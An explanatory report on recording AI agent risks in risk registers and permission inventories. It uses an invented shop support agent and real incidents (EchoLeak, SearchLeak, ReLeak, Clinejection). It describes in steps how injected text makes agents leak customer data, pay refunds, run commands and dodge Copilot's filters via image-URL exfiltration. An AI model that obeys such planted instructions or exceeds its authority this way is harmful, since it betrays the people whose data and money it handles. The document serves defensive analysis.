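# Risk registers and permission inventories for AI agents that act on external data

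## Risk registers, permission inventories and agents that read untrusted data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that it can call, over several steps, to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search function, a mailbox, a customer database or a payment service. The term has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, but the brief's working description has the same parts. An agent's output can be a command that another program carries out, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it.

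How much harm such a command can do depends on the agent's permissions. A write permission lets the agent change or send something, such as a file, record, message or payment, outside its own context (the text the model has to work from at a given moment). An execute permission lets it run code or commands. An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave, and some of these routes never appear in a list of tools. For example, Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the company's map of AI risks, describes an agent that leaks information through the address of a website it opens or of an image in its reply.

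Organisations already keep risk registers and inventories of what they own. A risk register lists each risk with its likelihood, impact, response, owner and status. A permission inventory is a newer record that lists what each agent can read, change, send and run, with which credentials and under whose approval. It is an open question whether these records can properly describe an agent that reads mail from strangers and can also spend money.

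Untrusted external data is any content reaching the agent that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered, such as mail from strangers. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) separates trusted from untrusted content by origin. It treats the prompt written by the system's designers as trusted, and retrieved documents, web pages and tool results as untrusted. Tool results are easy to overlook. If customers can type a delivery note, for example, any record in a company's own order database may contain text written by a stranger.

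Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. The name dates from 2022, and in the early cases the attacker was usually the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form, in which the attacker has no direct access to the system but plants text where the model will later retrieve it. They made it work against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. When the Bing sidebar in Microsoft's browser read the page a user had open, it followed instructions on that page even if the user could not see them. They also suspected that attackers might only need to give the model a goal, since it could work out the steps itself. They compared processing retrieved text in this way to executing code from an unknown author.

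### A hijack, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent on the email address listed on its website. The agent has four tools, which let it read incoming mail, look up orders, answer customers and pay small refunds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a tool's risk depends on what data it can access, what state it can modify and whether it can communicate externally. The support agent's tools are easy to sort by these criteria.

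| Tool | Reads | Changes | Sends out | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Email from anyone | Nothing | Nothing | None on who may write |
| read_orders | Customers' personal data | Nothing | Nothing | None on whose orders |
| send_reply | Nothing | Nothing | Email | None on the address |
| issue_refund | Nothing | Payment records | Money | $200 per refund, no approval |

Two of the tools, send_reply and issue_refund, carry write permissions. The agent has no execute permission.

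An attacker who once bought something cheap from the shop writes to the support address. The message begins with a routine complaint about a late parcel. Further down, the attacker has hidden a paragraph in white text on a white background, worded like an internal notice, with instructions to look up a certain customer's order history before answering, include it in the reply, and refund the sender $200.

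The agent calls read_inbox, and the tool returns the message as text. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, then combines the shop's standing instructions, the task, the earlier steps and the new email into a single prompt. Google treats this step as critical for security because everything after it depends on distinguishing the user's commands from the rest of the prompt. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, but the marks are also part of the prompt. A model has only learned to follow them, and nothing forces it to do so.

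If the injection works, the model's next output is a request to call read_orders with the other customer's name. Like the agent's legitimate requests, it contains only a tool name and a parameter, so it doesn't record where the instruction came from.

The harness passes the request on with the agent's credentials, typically a key that the shop issued when it set the agent up. The order system accepts the key as valid and returns the record, which goes into the context. Two more calls follow: send_reply sends the customer's data to the attacker, and issue_refund refunds $200, which is within its limit. Every check passed, without a stolen password or a faulty tool, because the checks covered only what the agent may do and not on whose behalf it was acting. An approval gate, which holds an action until a person or a fixed rule allows it, could have stopped the payment, but the support agent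 has none for refunds up to $200.

Afterwards, the log shows an authorised agent making permitted calls. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the same problem in a hypothetical procurement agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits its access to contracts and payments. The audit trail looks legitimate because every action came from a trusted identity.

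### The confused deputy and the limits of a fix

Computer security had a name for this failure, the "confused deputy", decades before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler serving two masters, with some authority from each and no way to keep the two apart.

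His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users pass the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user without permission to write to the billing file has no capability for it. This works because the compiler can store the user's permission separately from its own and specify which one it is using.

A language model has no separate places for instructions and data. This is the central argument of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and careless code pastes the field into a query that the database then runs. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate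 from the value so that the database never interprets the value as a command.

David C argues that a model has no internal separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, which includes both. Developers can try to detect injections, train a model to rank instructions above data, or mark the data as data, but these methods all add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after an organisation has applied its controls.

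David C says only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated, and his argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't prove the same of later ones. Designs that put the security boundary outside the model pose a more interesting challenge to his claim. The Frontier Model Forum describes one called CaMeL, which turns a user's command into code in a restricted language and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. The interpreter enforces the security policy, so the guarantee does not depend on the model noticing an attack. This narrows David C's claim to the model itself without refuting it, and he recommends safeguards of the same general kind.

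It is less clear how much such a design would help the support agent. CaMeL starts from a trusted user's command, but the support agent has no trusted user and takes its requests from untrusted email. The agent ought to act on some of that email, such as a customer's request for a refund on a broken lamp, so a filter that removed every instruction would also remove legitimate requests.

The remaining option is to limit the damage. David C rates the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A member of the public cannot browse other people's orders or approve their own refund, so under this rule the support agent could not do either while handling their email.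 The shop could partly apply this rule by using fixed code outside the model to limit read_orders to the verified sender's own purchases. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

### What a risk register holds

Risk registers commonly include hazards that an organisation can reduce but not remove. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely applicable template in Interagency Report 8286, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*. The current revision (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) replaced the October 2020 version. The ransomware entry below comes from its filled-in sample register.

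| Column | What goes in it | Ransomware entry |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A sequential number | 2 |
| Priority | Rank against the other entries | 1 |
| Risk description | A short scenario | An outside attacker deploys ransomware and the financial systems become unavailable |
| Risk category | A common heading, so that entries can be combined | System and Information Integrity |
| Likelihood | Estimated probability of the scenario | 0.9 |
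| Impact | Consequences without any further response | 0.9 |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | 80% (High) |
| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | Estimated cost of the response | $3.7 million |
| Response description | What the organisation will do | Segment the networks, improve backups |
| Risk owner | The accountable person | A named employee, with a backup |
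| Status | Current condition of the risk | Open |

A risk's exposure is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. In the sample, ransomware scores 0.9 for both, giving an exposure of 0.81, which is rounded to 80% and rated High. A computer stolen from the reception area has a likelihood of 0.75 but an impact of only 0.1, so its exposure is 7.5%. This risk is rated Low, and the organisation accepts it. An enterprise can also calculate exposure in money by multiplying the total loss by its probability. Many enterprises use words instead of numbers and read the rating off a grid of likelihood against impact.

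Multiplying likelihood by impact produces a score that doesn't show whether a risk is frequent or severe. A scenario with a likelihood of 0.1 and an impact of 0.75 would score 7.5%, the same as the stolen computer, which is more likely but less harmful. The labels lose more detail by grouping different scores together. In the sample register, Moderate covers both a lost laptop full of designs, which scores 56%, and a move of personnel systems to the cloud, which is entered as an opportunity and scores 25%.

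So the description column needs a complete scenario, which for Quinn and colleagues covers the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make the event possible, the resources affected and the expected result. In their example, a construction crew cuts a fibre-optic cable that nobody had protected with conduit, which interrupts communications to the data centre and takes the financial systems offline. If the description left out the missing conduit, the reader would not know what to fix.

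The template has no column for residual risk, although the accompanying text tells practitioners to record it after they have chosen a response. This gap matters for prompt injection because David C argues that no product will remove that risk. An organisation using the twelve printed columns would have to add a thirteenth to record what remains. The text allows for this, since it says registers are expected to have more or fewer fields than the sample and to link to fuller records kept elsewhere.

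### What a permission inventory adds

A permission inventory is a natural candidate for such a linked record. It differs from the software asset list that most security teams already maintain, though the two are easy to confuse. An asset list records what the organisation has. Quinn and colleagues count data, hardware, software, services, people and buildings as assets, and say the important ones should be assigned a value. The support agent would take up one line in the list, with a name, a supplier and a version number. That line would be identical for another organisation's agent that ran the same model in the same software but had read_inbox as its only tool.

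Hardy's compiler is an example of a risk that an asset list misses. According to Hardy, its code was correct when the engineers wrote it and became wrong when they gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory. Only a record of permissions would have shown that change, because an asset list would have included the same compiler before and after.

Such a record can be wrong, because an agent's declared permissions (what the record lists) may differ from its effective permissions (what its tools, credentials and environment let it do). The shop's entry for send_reply might read "answers customers", even though the tool accepts any address. A difference can also arise later, without anyone editing the agent. Many agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools offered by separate servers, and whoever runs such a server can change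 what it offers.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a case similar to the support agent. A company's agent sorts customer support tickets and retrieves account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier and gives it broad access at start-up without a thorough review. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions instead of renewing them for each request, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An inventory that listed only the ticket agent's own tools would miss that path. The centre recommends keeping a registry that ties each agent's identity to authorised roles, regularly reconciling it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key not in it.

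### "AI chatbot, medium risk"

Suppose the shop's risk manager enters the support agent in the register as "AI chatbot, medium risk". "Chatbot" is misleading because it suggests a program that only talks, and this one pays out money. The entry also omits the attacker, the route in, the asset and the harm. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a stakeholder who says only "I'm worried about floods". They point out that nobody can analyse this risk until someone adds the storm surge, the data centre, the damaged file servers and the lost revenue.

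"Medium" has the same defect as the labels in the sample register, and is worse because it isn't based on any likelihood or impact. The entry also lacks an owner and a response. It doesn't reflect the agent's permissions, which matter most. If the shop had launched the agent with read_inbox alone and added issue_refund a month later, nobody would have had a reason to update the entry. The entry also doesn't show that the agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out, a combination that some practitioners would forbid in any single agent.

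A usable description would be that someone outside the company emails instructions to the support agent, which follows them and uses its valid credentials for order records and outgoing mail to send customers' personal data to an address the attacker chose. The refunds need their own entry because Quinn and colleagues want each distinct impact entered separately. Neither entry has a likelihood yet, which would have to come from experiments in which researchers attack agents and count the successes.

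The $200 ceiling applies to each refund, so fifty hijacked messages could cost the shop $10,000. The shop could limit that loss by adding a daily total or an approval gate. The harm from a leaked order history has no such ceiling and can't be reversed. To address this, the shop could restrict send_reply to the verified address of the customer whose order the agent has looked up.

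## EchoLeak: an email assistant that leaked data without a listed write permission

The shop could try to make its support agent safe by removing send_reply and issue_refund, so that the agent could read but not act. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, was limited in roughly this way in early 2025. It could search an employee's mail and files and answer questions about them, but it couldn't send email. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, found that an outsider could still use it to take data out of an organisation. The attack, which they called EchoLeak, required only one email and no clicks from the recipient.

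### From an outsider's email to an outgoing request

Before Copilot's model answers a question, the software around it searches for relevant documents and puts them in the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to the discoverers' report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Only employees could ask Copilot questions, but anyone with an employee's email address could put text in the mailbox it searched.

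The researchers wrote one long email covering many workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave, so that it would match many ordinary questions. When an employee asked Copilot about one of these topics, the search placed this external email in the same context as internal documents. Copilot stayed within its permissions, since it read only what the employee could read.

The email contained instructions to pick the most sensitive item in the context and write it into a web address in the answer. In the researchers' first version, the address was a link, and the data left only if the employee clicked it. They then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically by sending a request to the image's address. The request carried the data, and the attacker could read it in a server log.

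The attack bypassed several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but it missed an email whose instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Another filter removed external links from answers but missed some link formats. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but the researchers found a Microsoft service on one of them that would fetch an outside address on request. They also got Copilot to leave the email out of its cited sources, so the employee had no sign that an outsider's text had shaped the answer.

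Ravia calls the underlying failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of the confused deputy problem. None of the filters enforced a rule against such use. They checked for suspicious wording, links and unapproved domains, and the researchers found a way around each check.

### Severity, victims and the fix

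Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical) under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both scores under CVE-2025-32711. Both scorers found that an attacker needed no privileges, no special conditions and no help from the user. Unlike the National Vulnerability Database, Microsoft also judged that the harm crossed from one security authority into another, and it counted a small loss of integrity.

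Neither score measures likelihood, though a hurried risk manager might use one that way. The same record does include a forecast of exploitation, which was about 7% on 16 November 2026. Microsoft had fixed the flaw about eighteen months before that date, so a risk manager who copied the forecast into the likelihood column would be rating a flaw that no longer existed.

Nobody has reported a victim. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited in its advisory, which exploitDog copied in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the attack worked against a live commercial product, not that criminals used it. In *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but it was real-world only in the sense that the product was real. They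 worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published the advisory on 11 June. Waiting until a flaw is fixed to publish it protects customers, but a register built from published vulnerabilities would not have listed this flaw while it was open.

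Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Customers could therefore have done little to mitigate the risk, which left the other three responses in the NIST template: accepting it, transferring it, or avoiding it by not using the assistant on sensitive data. They would have had to choose based on the assistant's design alone, without knowing that this flaw existed.

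### Why "read-only" was the wrong label

Reddy and Gujral describe Copilot as having read access to the employee's mail and files, and note that it "can't send emails on its own". A reviewer who built an inventory from its tools would therefore have listed no write permission, execute permission or outbound channel, and would have called the assistant read-only. That label accurately described what Copilot could change, since EchoLeak altered no file and sent no message. The harm was disclosure, which requires only that an agent can read data and that its output has some way to leave.

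| Question for the inventory | Answer from a list of tools | Answer from EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Who can put text in front of the model? | Employees | Employees, and anyone who can email them |
| What can it read? | The employee's mail, files and chats | The same, alongside the outsider's email |
| What can it change? | Nothing | Nothing |
| How does its output leave? | It appears on the employee's screen | The browser also requests any image address in it |
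| Where can those requests go? | No entry | Approved domains, and any address that a service there will fetch |
| Who can close the route? | No entry | The supplier |

An access review would not have filled these gaps, because it usually compares what an agent can read with what its user may read, and Copilot would have passed. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to NIST's catalogue of security controls. They place the retrieval of the email under least privilege, and the link and image under information flow enforcement, which governs where data may go after someone has legitimately read it. An inventory therefore needs to record where the text an agent reads comes from and what happens to its output, as well as what the agent can access.

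The output side is hard to record. Ravia published the list of domains from which Copilot's page could load images. It has about thirty distinct entries, several of which cover every subdomain of a large service. His team needed what he calls "tedious digging" to find a service among them that would pass data on. Few customers could repeat that work for every assistant they buy, but they can ask whether anything that displays, stores or processes the agent's output can load remote content or make network requests. If it can, or if they don't know, the inventory should list an outbound channel.

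The inventory should also list where evidence of a leak would be recorded. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), an article on a Brazilian forensics site about a later attack on Copilot, lists the records an investigator would need: the external emails received, the answers that contained image addresses, the browser's requests to outside domains, and the log of Copilot's searches. The investigator has to match these records against each other because each looks normal on its own.

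### Whether it was an ordinary bug

A risk manager could reasonably leave the label unchanged, just as organisations don't reclassify all web browsers whenever someone finds a flaw in one. Ravia himself counts the browser-policy bypass as a traditional vulnerability. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general category for injection flaws, fixed it within about four months, and reported no victims.

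Willison (2025) rejected that view on the day of the disclosure in a short post, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. He called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products" and argued that the same result follows whenever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Ravia likewise attributes the attack to design flaws common to such assistants, though his company sells a product to guard against them. If they are right, patching one route should leave others for researchers to find, and events in 2026 support this.

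In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that the victim clicked a link containing an instruction to Copilot. Copilot then searched the victim's mail or files and put the result in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing search engine passed the image request to the attacker. Bing's domain was on the approved list that Ravia had published a year earlier.

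Microsoft had a safeguard that converted Copilot's output to plain text. *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews, explains that the safeguard took effect only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image. The article also describes the ban on sending email or submitting forms as a guardrail, which attackers bypass by having the assistant write formatted text instead. By that account, the lack of a send tool makes an assistant look read-only, but it is a restriction with a known workaround.

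After Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, the EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, found three more routes for leaking data, which it named ReLeak. Antipov (2026) describes them in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report of 3 December. As with EchoLeak, each began with an external email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary request, and the victim did not have to open the email.

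- An image address again carried the data out through Bing, this time without a click.
- Copilot wrote the data into a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, and Microsoft's servers leaked it while processing the file in the background. This happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file.
- Copilot's code interpreter, an isolated environment for running programs, sent data out directly, although Microsoft's documentation guarantees that such environments have no network traffic.

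The image route is the closest match to EchoLeak. The other two are weaker evidence about read-only assistants, because a careful reviewer would have listed creating files as a write permission and running code as an execute permission. They do show how outdated a label can become, since an assistant that people remember as a search tool could do both by 2026. The code interpreter's effective permissions also differed from its declared ones, and in this case the supplier made the incorrect declaration. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no victims.

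The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes two more attacks that extend the pattern beyond the enterprise product. In Reprompt, one click on a Microsoft link let an outsider keep questioning a victim's Copilot after the chat had closed. The attack did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. ZombieAgent used ChatGPT's connections to other apps to leak data without a click, sending it out one character at a time through prepared web addresses. ZombieAgent is more relevant here because it involves a different supplier.

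Some other entries in the vulnerability catalogues provide only weak support. For instance, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records another information leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also scored at 9.3, but the description omits how the data left.

The pattern recurred in the same product, with at least one of the same relays. The evidence is clearly biased, because security companies choose which products to attack and have a commercial reason to publicise what they find, and much of their attention went to Copilot. It shows that such routes keep appearing, which is enough for classification, but not how often attackers use them. Each route was an ordinary bug that Microsoft could patch. But the routes were useful to an attacker only because the model processed outsiders' text together with private data and can't reliably tell instructions from data, and no patch changed that.

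For the same reason, severity scores are a poor guide to this class of flaw. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click. The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, and Varonis called it critical. A register that ranked assistants by the score of their latest flaw would have moved Copilot down in June 2026 and up again in December, when Cato published a flaw scored at 8.6, even though what an attacker could reach had not changed by a comparable amount.

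The objection is partly right, because an organisation can close an outbound channel. An assistant whose output appears as plain text, with no images or background processing, lacks the route that EchoLeak used. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict limit on what the browser may load to stop the automatic leak. They also write that EchoLeak would fail by design if external mail were kept out of answers to internal questions, but their table of defences lists the same measure as failing against the final leak. The table is theoretical, and they ran no experiments to resolve the discrepancy. "Read-only" can therefore be a fair label, but only if someone has traced the output and tested the limits on it.

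Removing send_reply and issue_refund would therefore not be enough to make the shop's support agent read-only. Suppose the agent keeps its two reading tools but only drafts answers, which an employee reads in a web-based help desk before sending. If the help desk loads images, a draft could leak an order history as soon as it appeared on the employee's screen, before the employee approved it. The shop could remove the refund entry from the register, but it should keep the data-leak entry, with the help desk's image loading in the description and the supplier's name beside the response.

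## Cline: a repository agent that read public issues and could run commands

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that programmers install in their editor or run from the command line. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and write the first response. Unlike Copilot, which could read a great deal but seemed unable to act, this agent could run commands but seemed to have access to almost nothing valuable.

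On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token (a credential that works like a password for software) to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Eight days earlier, security researcher Adnan Khan's blog post *Clinejection* had shown how a stranger could use the title of an issue to obtain that token.

### Dates and damage

The sequence below comes from Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Khan's disclosure, and the advisory text in *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026). Times are in US Pacific time.

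| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and gets only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly releases fail in a way that suggests tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
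| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old token |
| 17 February, 3:26 am | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 am | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 am | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

The unauthorised version was therefore the current release for about eight hours on npm, the registry where JavaScript developers download packages. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged it after 14 minutes and counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Neither Cline's post-mortem nor the advisory gives a download count. Some of the downloads may have come from automated systems, so the figure doesn't measure the number of victims.

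The only change in version 2.3.0 was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own machine. Likhith called OpenClaw a high-value implant because it can run as a background service with wide access to files and credentials. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, rated the impact low and pointed out that the installation did not set up or start that service, as The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports. This undercuts most of Likhith's scenario, which depends on OpenClaw running in the background.

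The GitHub advisory also lists the severity as low. That is fair for the package itself but understates the risk of the access behind it, because whoever held the token could have published malware instead. Khan found that the same route exposed the tokens for Cline's editor extension, which had more than five million installs. Cline replaced those tokens on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised version of the extension.

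### From an issue title to a release token

Cline's triage agent ran as a GitHub workflow, an automated job on a temporary machine. By default, the Anthropic component it used starts only for people who can already change the repository. Cline turned off that restriction so that anyone's issue would start the agent, and gave the agent a shell, a tool that runs any command. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), documentation from the month before, called the open setting a significant risk and reserved it for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as labelling issues.

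An attacker could cross three trust boundaries, even though someone at Cline could have believed that the triage agent met this condition. The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. Khan found only one secret directly exposed to it, the key for Cline's Anthropic account.

The workflow pasted each issue's title into the agent's prompt, which put a stranger's text beside Cline's instructions. When Khan tested a title containing an injected command in a copy of the repository, the model ran the command in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. Once the model ran an injected command, the attacker had the agent's execute permission.

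The next step involved the build cache, which stores downloaded software components so that later workflows don't have to fetch them again. GitHub let all workflows on a project's main branch read and write the same cache, so code running in the triage workflow could replace the stored components with altered ones.

Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version, loaded its components from that cache and held the publication tokens, so it would have run the altered components with access to those tokens. This makes the workflow a second confused deputy, although it contains no language model.

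Despite their name, Cline's nightly tokens could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces for the editor extension tie a token to the publisher, while npm ties a token to a package, and Cline used one package for both nightly and production releases. Cline's production release workflow required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with a nightly token could publish without running that workflow.

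It is less certain that the thief took this route. Khan attributed the failed nightly releases to someone tampering with the cache. He wrote that it was unclear whether they had come in through the triage agent, though he thought it the most obvious path. Rizwan explains the theft by the same route but doesn't identify the issue that began it, and AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* qualifies its account with "reportedly". The Hacker News writes that this is exactly what happened, but offers no further evidence for the first step. The case therefore shows that the route was open and that someone obtained a token it could reach. Organisations estimating likelihood should be more cautious about counting it as a confirmed prompt injection.

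### The token that Cline thought it had revoked

The theft did not have to lead to a release. On 9 February Cline set out to replace all its publication tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not display the exposed one. Two days later Cline assured Khan that the replacement was complete.

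According to Likhith, Cline's earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing, a safer method in which npm checks that a release comes from the project's own workflow. Plate (2026) inferred that the attacker bypassed this check with a long-lived token that could still publish releases.

An inventory copied from npm's management page would have repeated the mistake. Cline has since dropped long-lived npm tokens, and its staff must now test that a revoked credential no longer works. A permission inventory should therefore record the date and result of such a test for each credential it lists as revoked.

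### Permissions reached through shared infrastructure

The triage agent's declared permissions were to read code, write to issues and run commands on a temporary machine. It never inherited the release tokens from a user or service account, but it could write to a location that a more privileged program would later rely on, so its effective permissions included influencing what Cline published.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) has terms for part of this. It uses "ambient authority" for the credentials, network access and privileges that an environment automatically gives to whatever runs in it, and describes release pipelines as "privilege amplification". In its example, the agent triggers a powerful workflow itself. Cline's nightly release ran on a schedule, so the agent didn't need to trigger it. An inventory that recorded only which workflows an agent may start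 would have missed the connection between the agent and the release.

The permission inventory needed an entry for each place the agent could write, listing the programs that read from there and the credentials they hold. Such an entry can be hard to compile. GitHub gave workflows access to the cache even if their configuration never mentioned caching, so a reviewer could read the triage workflow's entire file without learning that it had this access.

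The information was public, though. Khan had described the technique in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), starting from a workflow with read-only access and no secrets. He later applied it to Angular, a widely used web framework, in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*. In that case he got in through a flaw in an ordinary workflow, with no AI agent involved.

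*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much a review can miss. It compares the outcomes of attacks in real GitHub workflows with those in three simulated test environments. Of 69 attack channels, 14 worked on GitHub. The best simulator, AgentDojo, classed 10 of those 14 as safe, and the other two missed all 14. In one attack, an earlier step in the workflow had put a credential in a configuration file on the real machine, while the simulated shell returned nothing.

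AgentDojo also predicted success for 8 of the 55 channels that failed, because it did not reproduce GitHub's restrictions on what a program can see or contact. Isbarov and colleagues chose some of the channels because they depended on such details, so these figures are not general error rates. They also note that none of the simulators was built for this purpose. But a list of tools leaves out the same details, and it can suggest that a channel would work when it would fail, or that it would fail when it would work.

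Cline's setup matched a pattern that Microsoft (2026) describes across several vendors. Untrusted text goes into a prompt, and the agent that acts on the answer runs in an environment with secrets and powerful tools. In September 2026 Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to the Anthropic component Cline had used, but their search doesn't show how many of those workflows let strangers start the agent.

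GitHub has since closed this link in the attack. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that, from 26 June, a workflow that an outsider can start may read the main branch's cache but no longer write to it. The new rule would have covered Cline's triage workflow. Other links remain possible. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports a separate finding that the open-trigger setting could let attackers steal GitHub tokens and gain privileges by chaining workflows.

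### Which register line would have caught it

Suppose Cline had kept a risk register in the NIST format in January 2026. The scores below are invented, but they are based on what each risk's owner could plausibly have known then.

| Register line | Likelihood | Impact | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent: a stranger's issue makes the agent run commands | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Release process: an intruder steals the publication tokens | 0.05 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
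| Link: a stranger's issue makes the agent alter components that the nightly release loads, which exposes the tokens | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45% |

The triage agent's owner would have seen a likely event with little impact, perhaps some spam and a bill from Anthropic. The release process's owner would have seen a disastrous but unlikely one, because only maintainers could change the release workflows. Both entries would score close to the stolen reception computer, a risk that NIST's sample organisation accepts. Adding the scores doesn't help, because the danger combines the likelihood of the first event with the impact of the second.

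The line for the link would have caught the problem if someone had known to write it. The triage agent's owner was unlikely to know, because the cache was mentioned in the nightly workflow's configuration but not in the agent's. A reviewer who began with the publication tokens could have asked which workflows held them, what those workflows loaded, and who else could write to the places they loaded from. Starting with credentials also shortens the search, because a project usually has only a few that matter.

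*Verifying build platforms*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software builds, tells users to look for proof that builds are isolated before they trust a platform at Build L3. If Cline's release line had included that requirement, checking it should have revealed the shared cache.

The response would have added only a few minutes to each build. Khan advised keeping caches out of any workflow that holds production tokens, and Cline has now done this. But the register line would also have needed an owner who read security reports, because Khan described the link to Cline on 1 January and nobody acted on it for 39 days.

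### Whether the agent had sensitive access

Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell where it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". On this reading, the combination is dangerous even if the agent can't reach any secrets. The alternative reading is that the triage agent did have sensitive access, through the cache, and nobody had recorded it. Which reading is right matters to the dispute over which pairs of powers an agent can safely hold.

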